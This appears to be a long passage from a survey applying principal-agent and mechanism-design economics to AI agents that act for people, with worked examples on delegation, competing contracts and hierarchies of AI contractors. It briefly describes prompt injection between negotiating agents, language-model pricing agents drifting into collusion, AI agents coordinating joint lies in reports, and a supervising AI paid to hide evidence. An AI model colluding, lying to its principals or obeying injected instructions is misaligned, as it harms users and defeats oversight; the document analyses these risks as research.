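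Sourbut and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the humans' total loss. The limit adds up the losses from misalignment, the systems' failure to get the best result for themselves, and scales that don't match. They checked it on randomly generated games, 25 at each setting. The humans did better as each of the four measures rose. In small games, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy when there are few outcomes. The payoffs were invented, so the results are weak evidence of how often real AI systems fail in each way.

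Sourbut and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no earlier work had examined the general requirements for principals to do well in such settings. Economists had studied particular markets, as Fershtman and Judd did, and had measured how much players who act for themselves lose by being selfish. The gap exists because economists usually start by asking which contract a principal will choose. Sourbut and colleagues leave that choice out, so their result is more general, but a principal can't use it to decide what to do.

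Comparing the two approaches shows that an owner who wants the most profit may deliberately choose an AI system that doesn't share her goal. In the battery market, an owner who makes her system less aligned earns 112 instead of 100, while the two owners' total falls from 200 to 176. When the companies compete over prices, both owners gain from less aligned systems. These gains don't contradict the limit on losses, because perfect alignment removes only one source of loss.

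### AI agents on opposite sides

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing companies over many rounds. The prompts asked each model to pursue its own company's long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, and small differences in the prompts' wording changed how much more. Prices were lower when the prompt reminded the models that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales.

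This partly resembles strategic delegation, since an owner's choice of wording made her agent more or less aggressive. But the rival saw only the prices, and in the one-shot models above, a secret prompt shouldn't affect the rival. Over many rounds, though, a rival can learn from past prices how an agent behaves and punish it for undercutting. Fish and colleagues found that worries about a price war helped keep prices high. The theory of repeated games therefore explains their results better than the theory of public contracts.

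In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), participants in an international competition wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then carried out more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at winning a larger share for their own side. Strategic delegation theory predicts the dominant agents' larger share if the other side recognises a tough negotiator and gives way. The warm agents' results suggest that a negotiator's manner can increase the total to be shared, which the battery model cannot describe.

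Some agents in the competition used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the other agent in an ordinary message. Models of competing hierarchies assume that only an agent's own principal can instruct it. That assumption fails if a rival's message can change the agent's goal or make it reveal its instructions. The rival may then learn the terms of a secret contract or get the agent to abandon a public commitment to be tough.

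An agent's ability also matters. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had language models bargain for buyers and sellers over consumer goods. Some models got much better deals for their users than others, and some went over their users' budgets or accepted unreasonable prices. The managers in Fershtman and Judd's model never make such mistakes. Delegation games account for them through individual capability, so they fit these results better than the older economic models do. The language models in all three experiments are now out of date, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a user with a weaker model may still get a worse deal.

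### Applying the five tests

Models of competing hierarchies have the right parties, and the right links between them, when each human instructs only her own AI system and the systems meet in a market or a negotiation. The links are wrong if a rival can manipulate the system through messages, or if the agent is a single company that runs the systems on both sides.

The assumption that an agent pursues the goal it receives may hold better for an AI system than for a manager, who also cares about her career and her free time. The assumption that rivals can see the goal and rely on it is much less plausible. It holds for short programs that everyone can read, but not for language models with private prompts.

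An equilibrium exists in the battery market and in the price example. Myerson's example shows that one may not exist when agents have private information. Roberson's conditions cover contests better than markets where a tiny price difference decides the outcome.

The theory gives definite predictions if we know how the companies compete and what they can see. Making the goals public raises output from 20 to 24 in the battery market but raises prices in the other example, so an economist who misjudges the kind of competition will get the direction of the effect wrong. If the agents can read one another's code, almost any outcome is possible, so the theory predicts very little.

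The evidence includes AI agents that act for different people, but none of the three experiments compares visible goals with hidden ones. A direct test would let pairs of people choose the plain or the aggressive goal for their AI systems in the battery market. In half of the pairs, each system would learn the other's goal before choosing how much to make. The theory predicts that people will choose aggressive goals and each system will make 12 batteries when the goals are visible, and that people will choose plain goals and each system will make 10 when they are hidden.

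## Several humans sharing several AIs: games played through agents and competing mechanisms

In a game played through agents, unlike in the battery market, every principal can pay every agent.

Suppose two companies each run an AI travel assistant, and two hotel chains, Anchor and Bell, rely on both assistants for bookings. Each assistant can describe hotels fairly or slant its advice, the first towards Anchor and the second towards Bell. If both are fair, each chain earns 2. If only one slants its advice, the chain it favours earns 3 and the other loses 1. If both do, travellers stop trusting them and neither chain earns anything. If each chain controlled the assistant that can favour it, this would be a prisoner's dilemma in which both chains would choose slanted advice and earn nothing.

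### Paying a rival's agent

Prat and Rustichini divide the game into two stages. First, all the principals simultaneously announce what they will pay each agent for each action it could take. Payments can't be negative. After seeing all the offers, each agent chooses the action that leaves it with the most money after costs. An agent's payoff doesn't depend on what the other agents do.

Let *t*ₘₙ(*s*ₙ) be what principal *m* offers agent *n* for action *s*ₙ, and let *G*ₘ(*s*) be principal *m*'s benefit if the agents' actions are *s*. Let *O*ₘₙ(*s*ₙ) be what the agent would get for that action without principal *m*'s money, which is the sum of the other principals' offers minus the agent's own cost. The actions *s*\* and the offers form an equilibrium, without randomising, if three conditions hold:

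1. Each agent does best by choosing its part of *s*\*. For every other action, *O*ₘₙ(*s*ₙ\*) + *t*ₘₙ(*s*ₙ\*) ≥ *O*ₘₙ(*s*ₙ) + *t*ₘₙ(*s*ₙ).
2. No principal would gain by buying a different outcome. For every *s*, *G*ₘ(*s*\*) + Σₙ *O*ₘₙ(*s*ₙ\*) ≥ *G*ₘ(*s*) + Σₙ *O*ₘₙ(*s*ₙ).
3. No principal pays more than she has to. *O*ₘₙ(*s*ₙ\*) + *t*ₘₙ(*s*ₙ\*) equals the largest value of *O*ₘₙ, so each agent ends up with exactly what it could earn without her.

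The second condition includes the other principals' offers because a principal who wants an agent to change its action has to make up for the money the agent would lose from those principals.

In one equilibrium of the hotel game, Anchor offers the first company 1 for slanted advice and the second company 1 for fair advice. Bell offers each company 1 for the opposite kind of advice. Each company therefore earns 1 whichever kind it gives, and both give fair advice.

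| First assistant | Second assistant | Anchor earns | Bell earns | Anchor's earnings plus Bell's offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | fair | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| slanted | fair | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| fair | slanted | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| slanted | slanted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the sum in the second condition. No outcome is better for Anchor than the one in which both assistants give fair advice, and the same is true for Bell. Each chain keeps 1 and pays 1 to the company that could harm it, so the payment resembles protection money even though the outcome is efficient.

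Equilibrium payments can also be larger, up to 3 for each company. At that level, each chain earns 2 but pays 3 for fair advice, so it loses 1 and does worse than in the original prisoner's dilemma. It keeps paying because if it stopped, the company that can harm it would accept the rival's offer, and the chain would still lose 1. The outcome is efficient because the companies gain what the chains lose, so an efficient equilibrium can be bad for the humans who delegate.

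### A game without an efficient equilibrium

In other games, no set of offers leads to the efficient outcome. Suppose a bank wants an overnight audit of its software. The audit is worth 3 to the bank, but only if two AI systems from different companies carry it out independently. A game studio needs one AI system for the same night, and either of the two would be worth 2 to it. The AI companies don't mind whom they work for. The efficient outcome is for the bank to get both systems.

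For this to be an equilibrium, the bank would have to pay each company at least 2, because the studio would otherwise outbid it at one of them. But the audit is worth only 3 to the bank, so it would not pay the total of at least 4 that an equilibrium requires. The studio has the advantage because it needs only one company and can choose which, while the bank needs both.

An equilibrium does exist if the parties can randomise. In Prat and Rustichini's equilibrium, the bank offers both companies the same random amount between 0 and 1.5. The studio picks a company at random and offers it a random amount in the same range. Their formulas imply that the bank gets both systems only 46 percent of the time. Otherwise it gets one, and may have to pay for half an audit, which is useless to it. The table compares this with the equilibrium in which a single company runs both systems and the studio bids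 the full 2.

| | Two companies | One company |
|---|---|---|
| How often the bank gets both systems | 46% | always |
| Bank's average gain | 0 | 1 |
| Studio's average gain | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average income of the company or companies | 1.96 | 2 |
| Total | 2.46 | 3 |

The bank could offer to pay each company only if the other also works for the bank. That would spare it from paying for half an audit, but Prat and Rustichini show that this condition doesn't restore efficiency, because each company still needs at least 2 to turn the studio down.

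Bidding in turn always leads to an efficient outcome with one agent, but not always with several. If the bank bids first, it can't afford to offer both companies more than 1.5 each, so the studio outbids it at one of them. If the studio bids first, the bank gets both systems, because the studio would have to offer more than 3 in total to keep the bank out and gains only 2 from winning. So the outcome here depends on the order, and in some other games no order leads to an efficient outcome.

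### The test of balancedness

To find out whether an outcome can be an equilibrium without randomising, Prat and Rustichini use a condition they call balancedness. It is simplest when each agent has two actions and cares only about money. For each principal, we list outcomes that she might switch to and give each a weight, which says how often it counts. The lists must match in one respect: each agent has to change its action equally often in every principal's list. We then add up what the principals would lose by making all these switches, counting a gain as a negative loss. The outcome is an equilibrium for some set of offers if the sum is never negative, however we choose the matching lists:

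Σₘ Σₛ *w*ₘ(*s*) × [*G*ₘ(*s*\*) − *G*ₘ(*s*)] ≥ 0

Here *w*ₘ(*s*) is the weight of outcome *s* in principal *m*'s list.

In the audit example, the bank's list contains one switch, in which both companies drop the bank and it loses 3. The studio's list contains two switches. The studio wins over the first company in one and the second company in the other, gaining 2 each time. Each company changes sides once in each list, so the lists match. The sum is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so there is no such equilibrium.

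The lists have to match so that the offers cancel. In equilibrium, the total offer to an agent is the same for both of its actions, as in the hotel example. If every principal's list moves the agent equally often, only the principals' benefits remain in the sum, so a computer can check the condition without knowing the offers.

With a single agent, only that agent can switch actions, so all the principals have to list the same switches. The sum then compares everyone's total benefit from two outcomes, and it is never negative if the chosen outcome is efficient. With a single principal, there is only one list, so efficiency again ensures that the sum is not negative. The inefficiency requires several principals and several agents, because only then can one principal need a group of agents while another induces them to switch one at a time.

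If agents have more than two actions or care which one they take, the lists have to match for each action separately, and the sum has to include the agents' own costs. Balancedness is then the test for a narrower kind of equilibrium, in which no principal would prefer another outcome at the prices she herself has offered.

Prat and Rustichini prove that an efficient equilibrium of this kind exists if agents can vary their actions continuously and extra effort always brings diminishing returns. A customer who wants somewhat more computing time from several companies probably meets these conditions, but the bank doesn't, because half an audit is worth nothing.

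Majority votes are another case without an efficient equilibrium. Suppose three AI reviewers from different companies vote on which of two suppliers gets a contract, and both suppliers can pay for votes. Even if the contract is worth ten times as much to the first supplier, there is no equilibrium in which that supplier is certain to win. It would pay exactly two reviewers, since it needs only two votes. But then it could save money by dropping one of them and buying the unpaid reviewer's vote for almost nothing. Adding reviewers to a panel therefore doesn't make the result predictable if outsiders can pay them.

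### Contracts that depend on other contracts

So far each offer has been a fixed payment for an action. A principal may want her offer to depend on what her rivals are offering. She can't see their offers, but the agents can, so she can base her contract on what the agents report. For example, shops that promise to match any lower price rely on their customers to report it. The theory of competing mechanisms studies contracts of this kind.

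Suppose the bank's contract requires both companies to report whether the studio has made a bid. If both report a bid, the bank pays each of them 2 for the audit. Otherwise it pays nothing. The studio now can't gain by bidding, because it would have to pay at least 2 for a system worth 2. The companies are indifferent and work for the bank, which gets the audit for free. The bank never has to carry out its threat to pay 4 for an audit worth 3, because the studio doesn't bid.

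The studio could use the same kind of contract, paying the companies nothing unless they report a bid from the bank, and then paying each of them 1.5 for refusing it. The bank would have to spend 3 to get an audit worth 3, so it has no reason to bid, and the studio gets a system for free. Both outcomes are equilibria with these contracts, whereas ordinary offers could guarantee neither.

Han and Leal (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents*. Contracts in which agents report any principal who deviates can support any outcome where every principal gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on her and every agent chooses its best action given the payments. More complicated contracts add no outcomes. If two principals share two agents, and each agent has two actions and cares only about money, any of the four combinations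 of actions can be an equilibrium.

The result is similar to Tennenholtz's theorem about programs that read one another, except that here the agents carry the information. It assumes that the agents report truthfully. *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) explains that with three or more agents, a single liar can't change the majority report, so no agent gains by lying alone. Two agents who disagree leave no majority, which is why the bank's contract pays nothing when their reports differ.

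If two principals' contracts each depend on the other's terms, a full description of either contract never ends. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, recount how economists dealt with this problem. Epstein and Peters (1999) constructed a set of messages rich enough to describe any such contract, but each message can be an infinite sequence of numbers. Yamashita (2010) had the agents recommend to each principal how she should respond to their private information, and showed that with at least three agents, nearly every outcome above the principals' floors is an equilibrium. Peters and Troncoso-Valverde (2013) proved a similar result for settings with enough players and no distinction between principals and agents. Their players commit to encrypted messages about themselves before they see anyone's contract, which makes harsher punishments possible.

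### What a theory of almost anything can tell us

Because nearly every outcome is an equilibrium, the theory makes no definite predictions. A forecaster can't use it to work out whether the bank or the studio will get the systems.

The theory identifies which contracts are dangerous. Suppose a job is worth 10 to a customer and costs either of two AI developers 2 to do. Each developer promises to charge 10, but to cut its price to 2 if most of its customers report that the other charges less. A developer that lowered its price to 9 would lose all its customers, because its rival's price would immediately fall to 2. So both charge 10, without having to meet or needing a long relationship in which to punish each other. A regulator could detect this collusion by finding the price-cutting clause in the contracts, but would miss it by looking only for secret meetings.

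According to the reply, we can still make predictions if we know that principals can't make their payments depend on reports, because Prat and Rustichini's simpler game then applies and rules out most outcomes. The "almost anything" result describes what we can't exclude when we don't know which contracts are in use. The reply is therefore useful to someone who writes a market's rules and can forbid such payments, but it helps a forecaster only if she can find out what the contracts contain.

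### Telling some agents more than others

Attar and colleagues show that even the theorems about nearly every outcome depend on the assumption that a principal's contract works the same way for all the agents who can see it. A principal could privately tell one agent how she will respond to the agents' messages, without telling the others. Some auctioneers do something similar when they tell only some bidders the lowest price they will accept.

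Such private disclosures can protect a principal from punishment, because holding her to her floor requires the agents' cooperation. Attar and colleagues construct a game in which two principals have exactly opposite interests and, with ordinary contracts, one of them can end up with her worst possible payoff. By informing one agent privately, she makes that agent's interests the same as hers. The agent then refuses to take part in the punishment, so she is sure to get more than her old floor. Some outcomes that the earlier theorems allow are therefore no longer equilibria.

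Private disclosures can also make new outcomes possible. Suppose one principal's decision is either 0 or 1, and her rival's contract should respond to it without either agent learning what it is. She can give one agent a random digit, 0 or 1, and tell the other only whether her decision matches that digit. Neither agent learns anything about the decision, but the rival can work it out by combining their reports. Attar and colleagues use such signals to coordinate two principals' decisions in a way that no ordinary contract can. They warn that manufacturers who sell through the same retailers could use private disclosures to collude more effectively.

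They also simplify the problem. A principal needs to ask each agent only for its private information and the signals it has received from the other principals, and one round of messages is enough.

All this assumes that the agents don't talk to one another. That assumption probably holds more often when people use AI systems from different companies than when they use several copies of one company's system, since a company can usually read what its customers tell each copy.

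### Tests with people

Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb (2020), in *Games played through agents in the laboratory*, tested Prat and Rustichini's theory with people as the principals and programmed computers as the agents. The principals offered payments for particular actions. The theory predicted the agents' actions very well, but the offers differed systematically from the predicted ones. In an earlier version with the same title (Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb, 2016), most offers led to efficient outcomes, but some were too low.

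Ensthaler and colleagues explain the differences with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more, and take other people's mistakes into account. The model also predicted behaviour in data not used to fit it. Because the agents were computers that always took the best offer, the experiment tests how principals compete but not how agents respond.

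Han and Leal tested the richer contracts on 214 people. In their main treatment, participants played 16 paid rounds in groups of two principals and two agents. Each principal wrote a contract with two lists of payments, one for when the agents reported that the other principal had deviated and one for when they reported that she hadn't. After seeing the other principal's contract, each principal could keep her own or deviate by replacing it with fixed payments. The agents saw the offers and told each principal whether the other had deviated. If their reports disagreed, a principal who had kept her contract paid nothing.

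In such a game, two agents can both gain by telling the same lie. The two AI companies in the audit example would earn 2 each, instead of nothing, if both falsely reported a bid from the studio. In Han and Leal's experiment, both agents told the truth in 67.3 percent of the cases that affected payments. They contradicted each other in 26.1 percent and told the same lie in 6.6 percent. Of the 68 agents, 20 never lied.

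Joint lies became more common when the agents had more to gain and as they got to know each other. Han and Leal estimate that when both agents had a reason to lie, the chance of a joint lie rose from about 9 percent in the early rounds to just under 20 percent by the end. It stayed below 5 percent in some groups and reached nearly 40 percent in others. Attempts to lie often failed, so agents in groups that managed at least one joint lie earned about 8 percent less than those in groups that managed none.

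It is uncertain whether AI agents would be as truthful. The people in the experiment couldn't talk to each other, so the truth was the easiest answer to coordinate on. Two copies of the same AI model could probably coordinate on a lie more easily, since each can predict the other's answer from its own. But developers train many models to be honest, and such models may refuse to lie. Researchers could repeat the experiment with two copies of one model, and then with two different models, to see which effect is stronger.

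The principals' payoffs came from two games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, each principal earned 40 if both agents cooperated, which was the efficient outcome. In the second, the gain from defecting alone was so large that the efficient outcomes were the two in which only one agent defected. The table gives the share of rounds with an efficient outcome.

| Agents | First game | Second game |
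|---|---|---|
| Computers that always report truthfully | 33.1% | 68.2% |
| People | 37.5% | 61.1% |
| Random choice of actions, for comparison | 25% | 50% |

Han and Leal emphasise that outcomes were efficient more often than under random choice, but the margin in the first game is small, with 37.5 percent of outcomes efficient. With ordinary fixed offers, the efficient outcome is that game's only equilibrium without randomising, so this would be a poor result for the simpler theory. When contracts can depend on reports, all four outcomes can be equilibria, so almost any result would have been consistent with the theory.

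The principals could have used contracts of this kind to agree tacitly to pay the agents nothing, as in the example where the bank gets its audit for free, but they didn't. Each principal's typical offer fell to zero for the actions she liked less but stayed positive for the actions she preferred, so the principals competed much as they would have with ordinary offers.

### Who can offer what to whom

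Many customers use AI models from a few developers, who set the prices for all but the largest customers. In the formal model, the principal is the party that writes the contract, so here the developers are the principals and the customers are the agents, even though the customers are the ones delegating.

Prat and Rustichini apply their theory to sellers in this position. They prove that an efficient equilibrium exists if each extra unit costs a seller at least as much to produce as the one before, and if buyers' benefits have diminishing returns and don't depend on what other buyers do. Judge Robert Bork had made a similar claim about contracts between firms and their suppliers. The conditions on costs and on benefits are both doubtful for AI.

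Suppose two customers each need one model. A large developer spends 3 to keep its model running, whether it serves one customer or both. A small developer spends 1 to serve one customer and 4 to serve both. The cheapest arrangement is for the large developer to serve both customers at a cost of 3, since any other way of serving both costs 4. But the small developer can profitably serve either customer alone at any price above 1. The large developer could therefore keep both customers only by charging each of them at most 1, and the resulting income of 2 wouldn't cover its cost. This is the same problem as in the audit example, with the large developer in the bank's position.

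The cost of keeping a model available causes this problem if it hardly depends on the number of customers. But if computing power is scarce, serving another customer becomes more expensive, and an efficient equilibrium is more likely. The money a developer has already spent on training doesn't cause the problem, because it no longer affects what the developer should do.

Customers also affect one another when they compete. If one law firm buys a better model, its rivals lose business. This creates the inefficiency that Segal described for a single principal, in addition to the one in the audit example.

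A large customer that negotiates with several developers is closer to the original model. It can offer each developer money for a particular service, such as reserved computing power, and a developer can accept offers from several such customers. But the developers probably care about more than their own actions and income, because each would like to keep a valuable customer from the others. Many contracts are also confidential, so a developer may not know what its rivals' customers have offered.

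Who writes the contracts also affects how well reports work. If developers write them, thousands of customers can report a rival's price, so one liar makes no difference. AI systems that shop for their users would make such reporting easy, because they compare many prices anyway. If large customers write the contracts, only a few developers report, and they could easily coordinate their lies.

These theories fit less well if the AI model itself is the agent. A model that works for two customers in separate conversations sees only one customer's instructions in each, so it can't report what the other has offered. It may also follow its developer's ranking of principals instead of choosing the highest payment.

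### What the five tests show

The links between principals and agents in Prat and Rustichini's model match those between large customers and the several AI companies they negotiate with separately, and those between businesses and the several AI platforms they pay for favourable treatment. For ordinary customers who pay published prices, the model fits only if the developers are treated as the principals. It doesn't fit users whose tasks are unrelated, because each of them has a single/single delegation.

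As in common agency, companies respond to the sum of the offers. The further assumption that they don't care what the other agents do is less plausible, because AI companies are rivals. Competing mechanisms also require the agents to know the other principals' terms and report them truthfully. Laboratory evidence suggests that most people report truthfully most of the time, but none of the experiments used AI systems that could choose what to report.

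Guaranteeing that an equilibrium exists is less of a problem here than for competing hierarchies. Prat and Rustichini's game always has an equilibrium if the parties can randomise and the agents can coordinate their random choices. When teams have private information, *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) can guarantee an equilibrium in general only by allowing contracts under which agents could gain slightly by lying or disobeying.

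The two theories differ most in how precisely they predict what will happen. With fixed offers, two principals, and agents who have two actions each and care only about money, the balancedness test shows whether the efficient outcome can be an equilibrium. If it can, it is the only equilibrium outcome when no one randomises, although payments can vary widely, as they do between the hotel chains. The theory of competing mechanisms determines neither the outcome nor the payments. Anyone applying these theories to AI therefore first has to find out whether the contracts in use depend on reports about other contracts.

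## Delegations that fit more than one cell

The models in the previous sections assume a fixed number of principals and agents. In some common arrangements, that number depends on what one counts as a principal or an agent, and the models' predictions change with it.

### One chatbot with a million users

A million people use the same chatbot. Its developer could spend $1.5 million to make the model's medical answers more accurate. The improvement would be worth $2 to each user, or $2 million in total, so it is efficient. There are at least three ways to count the parties.

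| What one counts | Cell | Model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user and her conversation | single/single | single principal-agent model | She gets a more careful answer if she pays for extra thinking time |
| All the users and the model they share | multi/single | common agency | Nobody pays for the improvement, because one user's $2 makes no difference |
| All the users and several rival chatbots | multi/multi | developers compete for users | The developer makes the improvement if enough users would otherwise leave |

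If each user brings in a profit of $20, the improvement pays for itself when it keeps at least 75,000 users from leaving. The wishes of the other 925,000 don't affect the decision. The developer would also spend $1.5 million on making the chatbot more flattering if that kept slightly more than 75,000 users, even if everyone else mildly disliked the change. Critch and Krueger see something similar in social media, where companies keep making updates that increase engagement, which is profitable but may not be good for users.

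To predict how the chatbot answers one user, we can usually ignore the others. To predict how the developer trains the model, we can't.

Critch and Krueger count AI systems by what they call operational separation. Programs are separate systems if they run on physically or virtually separate hardware and exchange little information compared with what flows inside each one. By that test, a million conversations could count as a million AI systems, even though a single training decision changes them all. The test helps identify which information each system has, but not whose incentives matter.

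### A lead AI that hires another AI

A customer orders a market report from a lead AI, which hires a worker AI to produce it. Different companies run the two AIs. The customer has a contract only with the lead, which is both her agent and the worker's principal, so neither team production nor Segal's model fits, even though she has two agents.

Suppose the report is worth 12 to the customer. Producing it costs the worker either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and only the worker knows which. If the customer dealt with the worker directly, she would offer 6. The worker would always accept, leaving her with a gain of 6. An offer of 2 would be accepted only half the time, leaving her with an average gain of 5.

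Now she pays the lead an amount *w* for a finished report, and the lead makes the offer to the worker. The lead can offer 6 and keep *w* − 6, or offer 2 and have an even chance of keeping *w* − 2. It offers 6 only if

*w* − 6 ≥ (*w* − 2)/2

which means that *w* must be at least 10. That would leave the customer with 2. She does better to pay the lead 2, get the report half the time and keep 5 on average. The total surplus falls from 8 to 5. A second lead above the first would raise the price of a guaranteed report from 10 to 18, and a third would raise it to 34.

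Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, describes this as a cascade of rents. Each layer knows something about costs that the layer above doesn't, and each takes a margin for it. But the cascade is avoidable. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, showed that delegation costs the principal nothing if she can monitor the agents' contributions well enough and the parties sign their contracts in the right order. In Mookherjee's summary, there are three conditions:

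1. The customer can see how much of the work the lead does itself, or what it pays the worker.
2. She signs with the lead before the lead talks to the worker.
3. The lead doesn't mind risk and can bear a loss.

In the example, the customer can charge the lead 6 in advance and promise it 12 for the report. The lead now offers the worker 6, because that earns the lead 6 for certain, while offering 2 would earn it 5 on average. After paying the fee, the lead breaks even. The customer keeps 6, as she would without a lead.

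The lead must owe the fee even if there is no report. If it owed nothing when the worker refused, it would offer the worker 2 and earn 2 on average instead of nothing. It would also earn 2 on average if it approached the worker first, offered 2, and signed with the customer only if the worker accepted.

When the lead could do part of the job itself, it matters whether the customer can observe how the work is divided. The lead's rent grows with its share of the work, so it subcontracts too little. The customer can correct this by subsidising subcontracted work, but the lead and the worker then have a reason to exaggerate the worker's share and split the extra money.

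*Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 2001) studies hierarchies with many layers. Contracts pass down the hierarchy, cost estimates pass up, and production targets pass back down. If the three conditions hold at every layer and the work divides neatly into departments, even a long chain costs the principal nothing extra.

Chains of AI systems may not meet these conditions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework in which AI agents and humans pass tasks to one another through open markets. A lead may draft several plans, match them to agents on the market and collect estimates of cost and success before choosing one. If it does this before signing with its client, it breaks the second condition. Tomašev and colleagues also note that a lead may prefer not to reveal its suppliers to its client, which makes the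 first condition harder to meet. Their proposal that agents deposit money before they start would help with the third.

Without communication costs, the customer can always do at least as well by writing all the contracts herself. A lead becomes worthwhile when the agents know more than they can tell her. Mookherjee reports that under the three conditions, and with communication costs of a suitable form, delegating to a supplier then beats the usual centralised arrangements, because the supplier can act on details that would never reach the customer. Many human users of AI are in the customer's position, since few have time to read what twenty agents could report.

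### Secret pay and team leaders

A lead can also be useful because it sees what the worker earns. In *Private Compensation and Organizational Design* (Buffa, Liu and White, 2021), two agents work on a project that fails unless both contribute, and each works harder if it expects the other to work hard. The customer wants to assure each agent that the other has a large bonus. But if pay is secret, she gains by cutting one agent's bonus without the other knowing, and both agents expect her to. She can instead give one agent the whole bonus budget to divide. That agent then knows what the other will get, but it keeps too much for itself.

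The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally skilled agents. A skill of 0.8 means 1 percent more effort from an agent raises the chance of success by 0.8 percent. Profits are relative to what the customer would earn if all pay were public.

| Skill of each agent | Profit if all pay is public | Profit if she sets pay secretly | Profit if the lead divides the budget | Lead's share of the budget |
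|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 96 | 85 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 56 | 68 | 60% |

The customer should appoint a lead when the agents are highly skilled, because secrecy then does more harm than the lead's greed, and set the pay herself when they are less skilled. The more skilled agent should be the lead. Buffa and colleagues also find that if both agents are very skilled, appointing a lead can benefit the customer even when the worker's bonus is public. The worker knows the lead is greedy and can therefore count on the lead having a strong incentive.

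With fully public pay, the customer gains nothing from a lead in this model. Sanchez and Hortala-Vallve (2005), in *Hierarchic contracting*, reach the opposite conclusion for agents who dislike risk and produce a noisy joint output. In their model, the lead works harder because its effort makes the worker's bonus more valuable, so the worker accepts a lower salary. This reasoning seems mistaken, because the worker can't see the lead's effort and has already agreed to the salary when the lead chooses how hard to work. At that point the lead gains by working less, and a worker who foresees this won't accept the lower salary.

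### Reports from one AI about another

Customers often rely on a lead to check the worker's output. Jean Tirole modelled the risk of collusion in this arrangement in 1986, with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor may find evidence about the worker, which it can hide but not forge. If the worker would gain 10 from hiding the evidence, it will pay the supervisor up to 10 to keep quiet. The principal therefore has to offer the supervisor at least 10 for the evidence or accept some concealment. Mookherjee notes that most later models, like Tirole's, assume that the agents keep their secret bargains, for instance because they expect to deal with each other again.

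This is a problem for the way Tomašev and colleagues propose to monitor long chains. If agent A hires B and B hires C, then B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A doesn't check C's work itself. It checks only that B can do so, which a trusted third party can certify. But the signature proves only who wrote the report, and the certificate shows that B can check C's work, not that B will report what it finds.

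*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) suggests letting the agent who knows more hire the other. Its example is an architect and a builder, but the same structure fits a research AI that writes a plan and a coding AI that turns it into a program. The coding AI can see whether the plan is careful, while the customer sees only whether the program works. Suppose the program works with probability 0.8 if both AIs are careful, 0.4 if only one is, and 0.2 if neither is. Careful research costs 5 and careful coding costs 10.

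| Arrangement | Research AI's bonus for a working program | Coding AI's bonus | Customer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI reports on the other | 12.5 | 25 | 30 |
| The coding AI reports honestly on the plan | 6.25 | 25 | 25 |
| The coding AI is the contractor | 6.25, paid by the coding AI | 31.25, before it pays the research AI | 25 |

Honest reporting saves the customer 5, but a careless research AI could offer the coding AI part of its bonus to keep quiet. The coding AI's own bonus doesn't depend on its report, so it has no reason to refuse. When the coding AI is the contractor, there is no report to falsify. It earns 10 on average if it pays for a careful plan and codes carefully, and at most 6.25 if it accepts a careless plan. Once it has a careful plan, it would also earn 10 on average by coding carelessly, so the bonus is just large enough to make it willing to code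 carefully.

The right contractor depends on the costs. If careful research cost 30, a payment calculated in the same way would be 62.5. At that payment, the coding AI would rather save the money and work from a careless plan, so the customer would have to promise it 75. Baliga and Sjöström find that in some cases the architect should be the contractor, and in others the principal should pay both agents and let them make side deals.

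The customer can also keep the coding AI's report secret, so that the research AI can't tell whether the coding AI stayed silent as it was paid to. Secrecy fails, however, if the customer herself can persuade the coding AI to accuse the research AI falsely, which would let her avoid paying a bonus.

Another protection is to let the worker deal with the customer directly. A worker who can turn down the lead's secret offer and respond to the customer's offer instead has more bargaining power, even if it never uses this option. The value of this protection varies across the models that Mookherjee surveys. In one model, where the lead knows the workers' costs exactly, the customer loses nothing by leaving everything to the lead, but in several others the customer does lose.

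Tomašev and colleagues also propose rules for who is liable when a chain of AI systems causes harm. If A contracts with B, B contracts with C, and C makes a mistake, A claims against B and B claims against C. They worry that in a long chain nobody will be answerable to the human at the start. They therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

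An agent needs money to accept liability. If a mistake costs the user 1,000 and the agent's deposit is 100, she bears most of the loss unless a company or an insurer covers it. The agent can avoid that problem by asking for her approval, but this uses up her attention. After too many requests, she may approve them without reading, which leaves her in the chain mainly to take the blame.

### Several copies of one model

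Suppose a programmer runs ten copies of one model on different parts of a program. The copies have different information because each has processed different files. Critch and Krueger would count them as several systems, and warn that treating them as a single agent hides the work of dividing responsibilities.

If every copy cares only about the finished program, none has a private interest to put first, so there is no free riding. The theory of teams with a common goal then applies instead of the theory of team production, and the remaining problem is coordination. Suppose two copies notice that a server has crashed. Exactly one should restart it, because if both do, they lose data, and if neither does, the server stays down. But the copies reason identically, so both will choose to restart it or both will choose not to. If each tosses a coin, they succeed half the time, and no other probability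 does better. A bonus wouldn't help, since the copies already want the same result, but numbering them and putting the first one in charge would.

Copies of a model can have different goals. When a chess program plays against a copy of itself, only one of them can win. In Malenfant's experiments, where each copy had its own payoff, some models helped their copies less than half the time, so using identical agents doesn't by itself eliminate free riding.

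Free-riding could also disappear if the agents are copies of the same AI and expect each other to decide alike. Economists assume that each agent takes the others' choices as given. In the online shop that four companies own together, a company that spends 10 gets back 7.5, so none of them spends anything. Four copies in that position might each reason that the others will decide as it does. Each would then be choosing between a gain of 20 if all four spend 10 and nothing if none does, so it would spend the 10. This argument is weaker if the copies have different prompts or information, since they may then decide differently.

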